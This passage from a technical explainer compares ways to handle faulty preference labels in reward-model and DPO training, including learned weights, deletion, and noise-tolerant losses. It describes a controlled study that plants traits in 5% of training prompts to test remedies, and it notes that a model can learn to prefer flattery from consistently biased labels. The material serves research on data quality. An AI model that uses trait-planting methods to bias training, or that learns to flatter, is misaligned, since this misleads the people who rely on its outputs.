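Splitting a training run into segments and updating the weights after each one can speed this up. Very short segments worked much worse, which suggests that a pair's immediate effect poorly predicts its effect on the finished model. Another option is to calculate each pair's weight from its text embedding instead of learning each weight separately. The resulting rule applies to new pairs and never sets a weight to exactly zero, so it never deletes a pair completely.

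In the main comparison, they trained a half-billion-parameter reward model on 155,577 votes from Arena visitors. The target set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. On a separate test set of the same size, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three methods that delete pairs by estimated influence and about 0.68 for equal weights.

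On these subjects, the reward model with equal weights did barely better than a model that always predicts 50%, which has a loss of 0.693. Raising the weights of science and coding pairs could make the loss much lower even if every vote in the dataset were correct. The comparison therefore shows that weighting can beat deletion, but not that the weights identify wrong votes.

The mixed-label experiments are more relevant to label quality. The team combined human votes with labels from Gemini 3 Flash and learned weights for the mixture. The resulting reward models did better than those trained on the human votes alone or on the equally weighted mixture. Gemini's labels alone had trained a worse reward model than a smaller set of human votes did, so the learned weights seem to have emphasized a useful part of a weaker source.

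### Planting a known trait

Benchmark gains are hard to interpret when nobody knows which pairs are faulty. Goodfire's controlled test avoids this problem by planting traits in 5% of Dolci's prompts, so that the team knows what each remedy should remove. It compares token filtering, which excludes the parts of a response that carry the trait, with three remedies that keep the data:

- Reward shaping changes the training signal so that the trait earns less.
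- Steering adjusts the model's internal activity along a direction associated with the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training. The model can then learn to show it only when asked, and developers leave the instruction out afterwards.

Filtering depends on recognising the trait wherever it appears. If the detector misses a fifth of the planted text, the model still learns from that fifth. The other remedies don't require finding every example, but the auditor must still be able to describe or detect the trait.

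### What automatic deletion can remove

Deleting low-confidence pairs can erase minority preferences. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the best margin is 1.39. If an audit deletes half of the votes for B, A's share of the remaining votes rises to 89% and the best margin rises to 2.08. If it deletes all of them, no disagreement remains, and the loss keeps pushing the margin up. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the change, because A was already the majority choice.

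Deletion can also remove hard but correct pairs. In the experiments of Gao, Li and colleagues, scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems were lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO for all four models:

| Model | All pairs | Easier half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

As noted earlier, answer format explains part of Mistral's large drop. Llama's drop may have another cause, since SimPO and WPO, two other training methods that kept all the data, lowered its score further, to 47.8% and 44.6%.

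Rare safety cases are a third possible loss from deletion. *SAFER* attributes its weaker results at higher deletion rates to losing unusual borderline cases that help the reward model generalise. That is plausible, but the results differ by only a few test pairs, and *SAFER* did not check which cases were deleted. If only 40 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 cover a particular kind of request, an audit could delete most of them without visibly changing overall accuracy.

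### Losses that tolerate noise

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the loss. Label smoothing assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This loss is smallest at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], so training does not push the model to be more confident than the assumed error rate allows. It also limits the effect of a wrong label. At a margin of −2, the slope of the ordinary loss has size 0.88, while the slope of this loss with ε = 0.4 has size 0.48.

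rDPO, the method that Jian and Yang found best under random flips, uses a different correction:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over random flips at rate ε, equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The model can therefore learn the same margins as it would from clean data, but dividing by 1 − 2ε makes training less stable as ε approaches one half.

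Gao, Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from label smoothing. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral and fell from 18.2% to 17.7% for Llama. But they set ε, the assumed share of wrong labels, to 40%, far above the estimate of 6% for UltraFeedback. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.41, compared with 2.75 when ε is 6%, so the test is only weak evidence about how label smoothing performs with a well-chosen ε.

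Changing the loss for other reasons helped more. WPO gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current model is likely to write. It reached length-adjusted win rates of 24.4% for Mistral and 23.1% for Llama, compared with 27.1% and 24.9% for Selective DPO. It achieved about three quarters of Selective DPO's gain over ordinary DPO without deleting any pairs.

For scattered mistakes, a noise-tolerant loss is an easy alternative to flagging, and it doesn't require deciding which labels are wrong. It helps little with consistent errors, because both corrections assume that errors are independent of the text. If most labels on one topic favor flattering responses, the model will still learn to prefer flattery on that topic, even if ε matches the error rate of the whole dataset.
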